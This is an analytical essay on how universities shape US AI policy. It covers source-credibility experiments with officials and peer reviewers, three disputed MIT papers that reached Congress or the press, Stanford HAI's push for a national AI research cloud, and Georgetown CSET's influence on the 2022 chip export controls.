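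Nobody appears to have published a count of witnesses by type across all the AI hearings since 2023. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) comes closest. It examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, and Leach says they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach is a strong critic of that industry and chose the hearings to study its influence, so they may not be typical. Still, they suggest that on AI, companies filled much of the role that Dye's theory gives to professors.

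Six hearings are also a small part of the total. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covers 28 AI hearings in that year alone, though it analyzes what was said, not how many witnesses of each type appeared. The group, which represents technology companies, reports that lawmakers began the year discussing a new federal agency for AI and ended it discussing rules for particular risks and sectors. If the debate settled that quickly, any early advantage for academics may have lasted months, compared with years on older issues.

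A proper count would also need a rule for classifying people at university centers. A U.S. House witness list for a hearing on AI in 2023 or 2024 includes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and senior fellow at the university's AI institute, and Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Both appeared under famous university names, alongside two witnesses from industry associations. Ho is clearly an academic, but Chowdhury's fellowship is harder to classify because a fellow need not be a professor or have a career that depends on peer review.

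The two main studies would probably classify researchers at university policy centers differently. Dye identified academics by searching for the names of major research universities, then excluded administrators such as deans and presidents. A researcher from Harvard's Belfer Center would therefore normally count as an academic. Kim and colleagues count the Belfer Center as a think tank, along with Stanford's Hoover Institution, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and Rice University's Baker Institute. Their list omits Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's AI institute, although both opened in 2019. As a result, neither study can show how much Congress relies on the university centers most involved in AI policy.

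Analysts at a university center may depend on donors who want to see an effect on policy, just as analysts at an independent think tank do. Dye warns that pressing academics to follow current debates could make them less likely to study problems before politicians care about them, which is what makes them useful. A university center set up to advise Washington on AI can produce shorter, more timely reports than a professor would, but it may be no more likely than other think tanks to have studied the next problem in advance.

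## What a university's name adds: experiments with officials and three MIT papers

Hearing and citation records show which institutions Congress hears from, but not whether a famous name makes advice more persuasive. A committee might cite a Stanford report because the work is good, or because it hopes Stanford's name will impress people. An experiment can separate these explanations by giving different readers the same text under different names. Any difference in how credible they find it is a source effect.

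### Experiments with policy analysts

Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, ran such an experiment with policy analysts in the government of British Columbia, whose job includes briefing senior officials. The analysts read summaries of research by academics, think tanks and advocacy groups on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples lower their taxes by sharing income. For half of the analysts, Doberstein randomly switched the stated authors but kept the text the same. The analysts rated each summary on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all".

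The analysts rated academic research as the most credible, followed by research from think tanks and then from advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress. Doberstein's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, published in Public Health Post, describes two of the texts, including a study by University of Toronto economists. Analysts rated that study very highly under its real authors' names. When Doberstein attributed it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher credibility rating fell by 68 percent.

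Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose half of readers would give the study the higher rating under the university's name, which makes the odds 1 to 1. Under the think tank's name, the odds fall 68 percent to 0.32 to 1, so about 24 percent of readers (0.32 divided by 1.32) would give the higher rating, or about half as many.

The other text was a minimum-wage study by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank. It had the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts when it carried Fraser's name. Attributing it to University of Toronto academics instead nearly quadrupled the odds of a higher rating. For example, if one in five readers would have rated the Fraser version highly, nearly half would have rated the Toronto version highly.

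Doberstein then repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016) reports results from 701 analysts in four provinces and describes a "credibility bonus" for academic research and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups. The published replication, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), confirmed the original findings in the three additional provinces. The 68 and 300 percent figures come from the first experiment. Each describes a single text, not an average, and they are probably among the largest effects.

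It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from being a university. Both think tanks in these examples have well-known politics, and analysts in the experiments found sources much less credible when they considered them more ideological. The analysts may have been penalizing ideology more than rewarding academics. If so, RAND might face little or no penalty, since think tanks on the left and the right both cite it.

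The experiments did not compare famous universities with ordinary ones, so they show the effect of an academic affiliation but not the additional effect of MIT's name. The participants were Canadian civil servants, who may well read research differently from American congressional aides working for an elected partisan. None of the texts were about AI. Analysts who know the minimum-wage debate can check a summary against what they have already read, but few officials could do that with a paper on training language models, so a university's name might matter more for AI. This is a guess. Credibility ratings also don't show whether analysts will use the research, since they may use work they rate poorly if it supports what their minister wants.

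Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what a name means to the reader. PsyPost's *How political leanings can skew perceptions of academic findings* describes one that attributed research to a fictional Central Illinois University. Some participants read that its faculty and students were liberal, some read that they were conservative, and some saw no university named. Liberals found the research more credible when the university was described as liberal and less credible when it was described as conservative. The label made no significant difference to conservatives. Hawkins's *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* describes an experiment in Peru that tried different messages to interest more than 2,000 government officials in a website summarizing development research. The officials much preferred American student messengers to Peruvian ones, although the research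 was the same.

### Famous authors and famous universities in peer review

Peer reviewers are specialists who judge content, so they should need names less than officials do. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. Both men also co-wrote the study. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the finance paper, and 534 sent in reports. Depending on the group, reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

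The main comparison used 313 reviewers whose invitations had not named an author, so an author's fame could not affect who agreed to take part. Of those who then saw Inoua's name on the manuscript, 65 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 23 percent of those who saw Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions, although both were identical in every version.

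This very large effect concerns a person rather than a university. Smith and Inoua both worked at Chapman University, and the researchers deliberately kept the affiliation constant because earlier studies had found that it could matter too. *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 review article, describes a study of a computing conference where some reviewers could see authors' names and affiliations and others could not. Those who could were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies.

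Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of a famous university against an ordinary one. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, they asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate abstracts, and varied whether the author worked at a high-status or a lower-status university. They found only weak evidence that the university affected the ratings. Real reviews could be more biased, since abstracts are short and these ratings had no consequences. Still, it makes sense that the effect was much smaller than in the Nobel experiment, because a Nobel Prize is strong evidence about its winner, while a university's name is shared by thousands of people and is weak evidence about any one of them.

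The newest study, *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), examined submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Reviewers score each paper, and when the scores are close to the cutoff, a senior reviewer called an area chair decides. Among 10,416 such borderline papers, those without an author from a top-25 computer-science institution were accepted less often than others with the same scores, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

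ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post their papers publicly before the decision. The gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors an area chair could have found this way, and 0.2 points for papers with no public copy. This suggests the chairs were responding to the names, although authors who post early may differ in other ways.

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether the chairs had held papers from less famous institutions to a higher standard. If so, accepted papers from those institutions should have done better afterwards than accepted papers from famous ones. The same should have been true of rejected papers, because fair chairs would have accepted some of those from less famous institutions. The researchers compared later citations, measures of originality and, for rejected papers, where they eventually appeared, and found no sign of a higher standard. Chairs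 may have used a famous affiliation as a roughly accurate sign of quality, but the test cannot confirm this. Citations are also an imperfect check, because famous institutions attract attention whether or not their papers are better.

### The MIT paper that Congress's researchers cited

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024). It described an unnamed US company with more than 1,000 scientists, some of whom received an AI tool for inventing new materials before others did. According to The Decoder's summary of the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations. The output of the top tenth of scientists supposedly rose the most, by 81 percent, according to the forum post *A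 widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*.

*The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the paper. Two of MIT's leading economists, David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, praised it. Acemoglu, who had won the Nobel Prize a few weeks before the paper appeared, called it "fantastic", according to Futurism. The Nobel experiment suggests that the support of such famous economists would have mattered more than MIT's name.

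In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who passed them on to MIT. TechCrunch reported this in *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. MIT began a confidential review in early February.

While that review was private, the paper reached Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, dated March 27, 2025, summarized Toner-Rodgers's study and two others. The other two had found that AI helped less experienced software developers and customer-service agents most, whereas his found the largest gains among the most productive scientists. CRS said this difference, which may not have been real, was probably due to the tools studied. It also repeated the paper's claim that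 the company had fired 3 percent of its scientists, mostly those who were worst at judging which ideas to test.

Five days later Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited the paper in a speech, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde 2025). She used it and two other studies as evidence that high performers gain most from AI on complex tasks, and said that inequality in the labor market would probably grow as a result. The bank's online copy of the speech still cited the paper without a correction in July 2026.

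On May 16, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint site arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, and contacted the journal where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. MIT said that he was no longer at the university, but cited student privacy law in declining to disclose what the review had found. Acemoglu and Autor said in the same statement that nobody should rely on the findings. The paper therefore can't be used to estimate how much AI helps scientists, though its problems don't show that AI helps them little.

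CRS removed the summary and quoted MIT's warning in a revised paper, also dated May 16. It kept its conclusion about how much remained unknown, but the evidence now looked less mixed because both remaining studies found that AI helped newer workers most.

It is confirmed that a congressional agency passed on an MIT paper that MIT later disavowed. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, which collects references to the affair, also lists the CRS paper and Lagarde's speech. The harm was probably small, because CRS used the study to describe a problem, which is conceptual use, and there is no sign that a bill or a vote depended on it.

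It is also uncertain whether CRS chose the study because of MIT's name. The original CRS paper does not mention MIT. It explains that few case studies existed, and that in all three the employer had given the tool to some workers before others, which allows a fair comparison. This is a sensible way to choose studies, but a good design is only useful if the data are real, and CRS had to trust that they were. CRS also did not tell Congress that the study had not been peer reviewed.

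### The 95 percent and 80 percent figures

The second paper came from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab that works on ways for AI agents to find and cooperate with one another. *The GenAI Divide* (2025) claimed that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. It based this broad claim on thin data from interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 business leaders at conferences and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects.

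The press spread two versions of the number. Fudzilla, a technology news site, wrote that 95 percent of organizations had seen no measurable return. Futurism wrote that only 5 percent of AI pilot programs led to rapid growth in revenue, and that the report had "spooked investors" in August 2025. The claims differ because the organizations with no measurable return could include some that never ran a pilot.

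In the report's own figures, 60 percent of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into successful use. By that count, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did better, with about 40 percent of organizations putting them into use. Critics objected to the small samples and the loose definition of success. The authors also had an interest in the result, since they recommended tools that learn and act as agents, which is close to what NANDA develops.

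MIT does not appear to have disavowed the report as it did Toner-Rodgers's paper. It had less reason to, because the report drew a weak inference, while the doubt about Toner-Rodgers's paper was whether its data existed. It is unclear whether policymakers used the report's figure. Fudzilla mentioned it in an article on the Bank of England's warning about AI share prices, but that doesn't show that the Bank relied on it. The figure also reflects the tools of early 2025 rather than current ones.

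The third paper was about ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management wrote it in 2025 with employees of Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products. They examined about 2,800 attacks and attributed roughly 80 percent of those in 2024 to attackers who used AI. Even if that were true, AI could have played a part in fewer than 80 percent of the attacks, because a gang that once used a chatbot to improve an email could carry out a hundred others without AI.

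An article from the Sloan School repeated the figure, and the *Financial Times* cited it. In the fall of 2025 Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware groups, objected that the paper labeled almost every major group as an AI user without evidence. The paper even included Emotet, a much older piece of malware. The Sloan School took the paper off its website, and the paper's lead researcher at the school said the team was preparing an updated version. As with the NANDA report, it is unclear whether any lawmaker or federal agency used the figure. A false figure of this kind could lead an agency to spend money on defenses against AI when most victims needed better passwords and backups.

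Of the three MIT papers, one was by a student, one came from a Media Lab project, and the third was a business-school working paper written with a company. The university as a whole had not checked any of the findings before they appeared, and none of the papers had passed peer review. Readers could not have learned this from the words "MIT study" in a headline.

### Is a name a reasonable shortcut?

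Doberstein told UBC Okanagan News (*Do think-tanks matter?*, 2016) that many of the analysts were taking shortcuts and "giving academics a free pass". Elsewhere he called it prudent to sort competing reports by source, because he considers most think-tank work fundamentally advocacy, but he thought the analysts probably went too far.

One argument for relying on names is that aides often can't check research themselves. An aide who covers AI along with several other subjects may have an afternoon to prepare for a hearing, and couldn't rerun an economist's analysis even with a month. Everyone, including scientists reading outside their own field, trusts sources they can't check. A well-known university selects its researchers carefully and has a reputation to lose, so its name is some evidence of good research. The ICLR results are consistent with this, and so is *Blinding reduces institutional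 prestige bias during initial review of applications*, a 2024 study of an award for young scientists. Hiding institutions from reviewers reduced the advantage of applicants from prestigious ones but didn't eliminate it, so some of that advantage may have reflected better applications.

Officials might also judge research worse if they ignored the institution's name, because they seem to pay little attention to methods. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 US local officials to choose between hypothetical programs with randomly varied evidence. Evidence from a randomized experiment made officials only 2.2 percentage points more likely to recommend a program than evidence from a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance. Raising the number of people studied from 20 to 5,000 added 3.2 points. Reporting a large effect instead of none added 28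 points and also made officials think the study was more reliable. However, fewer than 1 percent of the officials emailed took part, and the experiment did not name any institutions.

The same result is a reason to doubt the shortcut. All three MIT papers reported very large numbers, and if officials treat a large number as a sign of good research, a famous name will only add to their confidence. The name would then be least useful for judging the claims that most need checking.

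Doberstein's experiments did not measure the quality of the research, so they can't show whether the analysts trusted universities too much. In his first example, the odds of a higher rating were about three times as great under the university's name as under the think tank's. That difference would be fair if the odds that a university study is sound were also about three times those of a study from that think tank, and they may be. The experiments also can't show how much good work officials miss because it comes from somewhere they distrust.

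Famous names also lead people to make the same mistake together. If each aide judged a paper separately, only some would be fooled, but when they all defer to MIT, one bad paper can mislead a central bank and Congress's research service in the same week. A university's reputation helps little while the university keeps its doubts confidential. For about seven weeks, Congress had a summary of a paper that MIT was already investigating.

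A rule against citing work that has not been peer reviewed would have excluded all three papers, but it would also exclude much current AI research. CRS's summary of the software-developer study also linked to a working paper. A much less restrictive approach would be to state in each summary whether anyone outside the research team had seen the data, and whether the authors stood to gain from the result. For the materials study, CRS could have asked the first question in a single email, and it could also have called someone who knew the subject. Two of the world's most respected economists had praised the paper, but the person who questioned it was a computer scientist who knew something about materials.

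## Stanford's AI institute and shared computing for researchers

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) brought Congress a proposal, whereas the MIT papers gave officials research findings. HAI wanted the government to give university researchers the computing power and data that large technology companies already had. Congress took the first step toward this within about a year.

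### From a letter to a law

HAI's directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, called for a "national research cloud" in late 2019. HAI then led the presidents and provosts of 22 universities in writing to President Trump and Congress, according to *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The letter's text, published as Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud*, argues that universities do the long-term research that companies later build on, but could no longer afford to do it in AI. Training one leading language model cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars at list price. The universities asked for free or heavily discounted computing, staff to help researchers use it, and better access to government data, such as Medicare health records. The letter said the government could build the machines at national laboratories,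 rent them from cloud companies, or do both. It said the White House science office should first appoint a task force from universities, government and industry to write a plan within six months.

The universities' proposal was an argument for spending money, not a study. Its premise was reasonable, since the cost of training leading models was rising quickly. But the universities did not compare a national cloud with simpler ways to help, such as larger grants for researchers to buy their own computing.

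In June 2020 Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, joined a bipartisan group in the House to introduce a bill to create such a task force. Congress included the bill in the defense law it passed on January 1, 2021, but provided no money for the cloud itself.

Li served on the task force in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 the task force recommended starting with a pilot, and President Biden ordered one that October in his executive order on AI. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) opened in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF). It continued after President Trump revoked Biden's order, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

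The pilot connects researchers and teachers with computers, data, models and software that agencies and companies provide. It reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. They include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

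NSF considers this proof of both demand and impact. It is good evidence of demand, although almost anything useful is in demand when it is free. To show impact, NSF would need to find out what the same teams would have done without the pilot, perhaps by tracking applicants it turned away.

### The position in late 2026

The CREATE AI Act would put the resource into law. The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but that Congress ended without passing it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025. The committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025), which lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. Senators reintroduced their own version that April.

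None of the AI bills the committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said then that they might be combined for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, the CREATE AI Act will have to start again in a Democratic House, but it has enough Democratic sponsors that this should not hurt its chances much.

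NSF has gone ahead without the law. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego center, which will run a permanent operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award averages $7 million a year and covers a web portal, training, user support and coordinating whatever computing others provide. That is modest compared with the $12 billion a year that Li and Etchemendy also urged the government to spend on AI in 2019, though their figure covered far more than a research cloud.

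The CREATE AI Act may therefore change less than its long history suggests. The House Science Committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), specifies no funding amount. It requires NSF to establish the resource only if the agency's director decides that the pilot has succeeded. It would open the resource to some small businesses with federal funding and let NSF charge for use beyond a free tier. The act's main benefit would probably be permanence, because a future director could not quietly drop a program required by law, though Congress could still underfund it.

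### How much Stanford contributed

The timing supports HAI's claim to have influenced the 2020 law, since its call came at least five months before the bill. HAI and the bill's sponsors also both wanted a task force from government, universities and industry to plan a shared source of computing and data. Task forces are common, so proposing one is weak evidence of influence, but the combination of details is fairly specific.

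The idea's path to Congress is also clearly documented. The universities wrote to lawmakers, the bill's sponsors publicly thanked them for their support, and Li then joined the task force. In Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Michael Sellitto, then HAI's deputy director, claimed only "some credit for the idea", which seems fair.

Something similar might have happened without HAI. VentureBeat (2020) credited Li and Etchemendy with proposing the cloud first, but Stanford HAI says only that they were "among the first". The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, had published a 20-year plan in 2019 that included more data sharing and a national center. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, backed the cloud, and his commission wanted universities, companies and government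 to work together more. Congress was also ready to act on AI. The same defense law created a White House office for AI and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on managing AI risks.

Some kind of shared computing program would probably have started within a few years even without HAI. HAI most likely made it happen sooner and shaped its design, including the decision to combine computing with government data.

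Stanford's reputation seems to have mattered mainly because it helped HAI recruit allies. According to MeriTalk, the sponsors of the 2020 bill said that support from the country's "preeminent research universities" showed how critical the bill was. They were not evaluating a research finding, unlike readers in the experiments on university names, who judged the credibility of a text. The sponsors' statement is close to symbolic use, but it cited the universities themselves instead of their research.

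HAI had the support of 22 of the top 30 computer-science universities, and by the end of June 2020 it also had Amazon's cloud division, Google, IBM and Nvidia. With that backing, its request for free computing did not look like a grant application from a single university. The coalition also gave lawmakers local reasons to care. Ohio State University, for example, endorsed the bill that a senator from Ohio had introduced. A little-known college would have struggled to assemble such a group, but MIT or Carnegie Mellon could probably have done it, so the advantage belonged to a few famous universities rather than to Stanford alone.

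### The boot camp, the AI Index and testimony

HAI's best-known channel to Congress is a three-day boot camp for congressional staff on the Stanford campus. It began in 2022, too late to influence the 2020 law, but it may have helped keep Congress interested in what followed.

Mid-level and senior staff apply, and HAI excludes fellows because it wants to train permanent employees. It pays for flights, housing and meals, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*, and says that it follows congressional ethics rules. HAI balances each group by party and chamber, and applications rose 40 percent in 2023, according to VentureBeat. Travel disclosures compiled by LegiStorm show 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. (Stanford HAI (2023) counted 28 in the second year.)

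Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the program for August 2026, lists 24 staffers, split almost evenly between the parties. They are a tiny share of congressional staff, but some were well placed. The aides who handle AI for Obernolte and for Senator Mike Rounds, a sponsor of the Senate's CREATE AI Act, attended. So did staff of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees, which decide how much NSF can spend. The House committee had already approved the bill by then, so the boot camp could not have won that vote. A sponsor's aide may also attend because the office already agrees with HAI.

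Most of the teachers were Stanford academics. They covered data, chips, health care, education, energy, national security and the law. One hour dealt with safe and robust AI, and its description focuses on driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft. Other sessions covered AI governance and agents, including the problem of handing control to software. The sessions are a reasonable introduction for a generalist, but an aide who had to judge whether a company's most capable model was safe to release would need much more.

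In 2024, Johns Hopkins and Princeton ran training similar to HAI's, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). About 50 staffers attended the Johns Hopkins session and did not have to leave Washington to do so.

HAI also publishes the AI Index, an annual report that measures the progress of AI. An aide can take a figure from it without adopting any of HAI's proposals, so most of its influence is probably conceptual. That influence is much harder to connect to a particular law than the influence of the research cloud proposal, which came with a request that Congress could grant.

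HAI's people also advise the government in person. Li has testified before the House and the Senate. Rob Reich, an HAI associate director, spent 2024 and 2025 on leave as a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested advanced models. Such help no longer seems necessary for the CREATE AI Act. When Obernolte promoted it at a hearing in April 2025, none of the four witnesses came from Stanford (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*).

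### Who stood to gain

The universities that asked for the research cloud would also be among its main users. In the same letter, they told Congress about a real problem and asked for money. HAI still does both, and its welcome note in the 2026 boot camp program is an example of the argument it makes to staffers, that American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research. This may be true, but the appropriations staff who attended heard it from people whose field would receive the money.

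Technology companies also had a financial interest. The 2020 letter proposed renting machines from commercial cloud providers as one option. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft all sell such services, and Nvidia sells the chips. In the pilot, companies have contributed resources rather than only renting them out, but they could still benefit because a student who learns on one company's products may well keep using them.

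HAI has close ties to this industry. Li was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud until September 2018, about a year before she called for the research cloud, and she now runs an AI company. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who spoke at the 2026 boot camp, chairs the board of Google's parent company. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke at an HAI dinner while Congress was considering tighter limits on chip exports. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that Nvidia's view of the rules on chip sales is "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy".

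None of these ties is a donation. Asked about funding in 2023, Russell Wald, then HAI's director of policy, said his division took no corporate money. The boot camp's main funder was the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to a summary of press coverage by Best of AI. Wald's answer covers only the part of HAI that deals with Congress, not the rest of the institute, whose professors do most of the teaching.

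HAI can also reply that Stanford needed the cloud less than most. Stanford HAI names Stanford alongside Google and Microsoft as a wealthy institution, and Sellitto said that elite universities could probably raise the money for ambitious projects themselves. If so, poorer colleges would gain the most, and Stanford was partly arguing for its competitors. This is a fairly good answer to the charge of selfishness, but even a sincere proposal may still need checking by someone with nothing to gain. The task force was a poor substitute for that check, because Congress asked it how to build the resource and one of its members had proposed the idea.

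### Research access or AI safety

The resource's purposes under the committee's bill are to advance AI research, develop the workforce's skills and expand the country's research capacity. Safety comes up only in the bill's provisions for training new users and its rules for reviewing what the resource offers. At the 2025 hearing, held after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model, Obernolte's argument for the bill was mostly about competition with China.

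In *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the Senate sponsors promise work on the safety, reliability and trustworthiness of AI. The resource's official goals also include progress on security and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

Shared computing could reduce risk by letting researchers with no stake in a company test its claims. A university team with enough computing can look for dangerous behavior in any model available for download, but computing alone does not let it test models that companies keep private. The Senate bill would add structured access to models and a joint project with NIST on places to test them, which might help more. Researchers can also use the same computers to make AI more capable, and the House bill reserves no share of them for safety research.

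The program is therefore mainly about research access. NSF could show how much the program also contributes to safety by publishing the number of safety projects and the computing time they received.

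## Georgetown's security center and the chip export controls

Stanford's AI institute asked the government for more computing power for American researchers, while researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how the government could limit China's access to computing power. CSET opened in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. By October 2022, several of its researchers had moved to the White House, and the United States had stopped selling China its best AI chips.

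It did so through export controls, rules that require a government license to sell certain goods or technology abroad. They are probably the most consequential AI policy that a university center has helped shape, so it matters whether CSET's research led to them and whether that research was right.

### Why CSET focused on chipmaking tools

In late 2018 the Commerce Department asked for advice on controlling AI exports. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, replied in January with a letter, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (Matheny 2019). He opposed controls on most AI software, because it is easy to copy and hard to define in a regulation, and on AI chips, because China would respond by making its own. Instead, he recommended controlling the machines that make chips. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produced more than 90 percent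 of these machines, which are too big, fragile and complicated to steal or copy easily.

Matheny's example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. The US government blocked Intel from supplying its processors, so China used processors of its own design, and the machine became the fastest in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, while Chinese chip designers gained the money and the experience. (Matheny dated the ban to 2016, but one of his own references is a news article about it from April 2015.)

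*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*, by CSET researcher Saif Khan, identified the most important chipmaking machines (Khan 2019). Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and costs more than $100 million. ASML and Japan's Nikon are the only makers of the next best kind, immersion machines.

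Khan made two predictions that later events can test. He thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. He also thought that without foreign tools, Chinese factories would eventually be limited to 90-nanometer chips at best. (Each generation of chips has a name in nanometers, and a smaller number means a newer and more efficient chip. Leading AI chips were at 16 nanometers or below.)

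Carrick Flynn, also at CSET, argued in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020) that if the United States restricted chips before it restricted tools, China would use the tools to make replacements. He therefore called AI chips "not yet a promising target". Two months later, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020), he and Khan argued that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced factories if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to sell it the equipment.

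Khan set out the complete plan in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021). The three countries would deny China advanced tools but keep selling it chips for civilian use, refusing only buyers such as the military, supercomputing centers and human-rights violators. Khan thought a broad ban on chips could permanently damage American chipmakers, because private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips. He also wanted China to keep depending on imported chips, because it might then accept conditions on how it used them.

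The plan was unusually specific for think-tank work. Khan compared possible cutoffs, estimated what toolmakers would lose under each, and proposed research funding to compensate them. The plan's weakest assumption was that officials could tell civilian buyers in China from military ones.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who had all studied technology and national security at CSET, worked there too. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, an August 2025 article based on interviews with more than ten former officials and experts, covers the group in detail. Chhabra had co-written a February 2020 report that urged the United States and its allies to coordinate their terms for selling AI chips to China. In August 2020, Buchanan had described computing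 power as a key input to AI and warned that the chance to restrict China's access was probably running out.

Buchanan came on loan from Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). Matheny hired him, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month. He later directed technology and national security at the National Security Council and then became the White House special adviser for AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

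Georgetown contributed partly through its legal status as a university. Universities can lend staff without the certification that most independent think tanks need, which probably made it easier to move one of the policy's main advocates into the government. There is little sign that Georgetown's name persuaded anyone to restrict chips.

In the spring of 2022, Alan Estevez took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department. WIRED reports that Matheny and Chhabra told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. Matheny left the White House that June, before the rule came out, and soon became head of RAND.

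### The rule and the reports compared

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls on October 7, 2022. The comparison below sets Khan's 2021 advice beside the rule. It draws on the bureau's summary, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and the rule's text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A "presumption of denial" means officials will normally refuse a license.

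| Subject | Khan's advice | October 2022 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools for Chinese-owned factories | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Cutoff for processor chips | 28 or 16 nanometers would work for longer than 45 | 16 or 14 nanometers and below |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Possible exemption, with conditions | Case-by-case review |
| Japan and the Netherlands | Act together with them | The United States acted first |
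| AI chips | Allow civilian sales | Presumption of denial for all of China |
| Chips made abroad with US technology | Restrict narrowly | Restrict advanced AI chips bound for China |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | Not in the bureau's summary |

The rule closely matches the advice on tools. Both use a cutoff of 16 nanometers, but any engineer might have chosen that number because it is roughly where manufacturers adopted a new transistor design. The different treatment of Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories is somewhat better evidence of influence, though American allies would have asked for that anyway.

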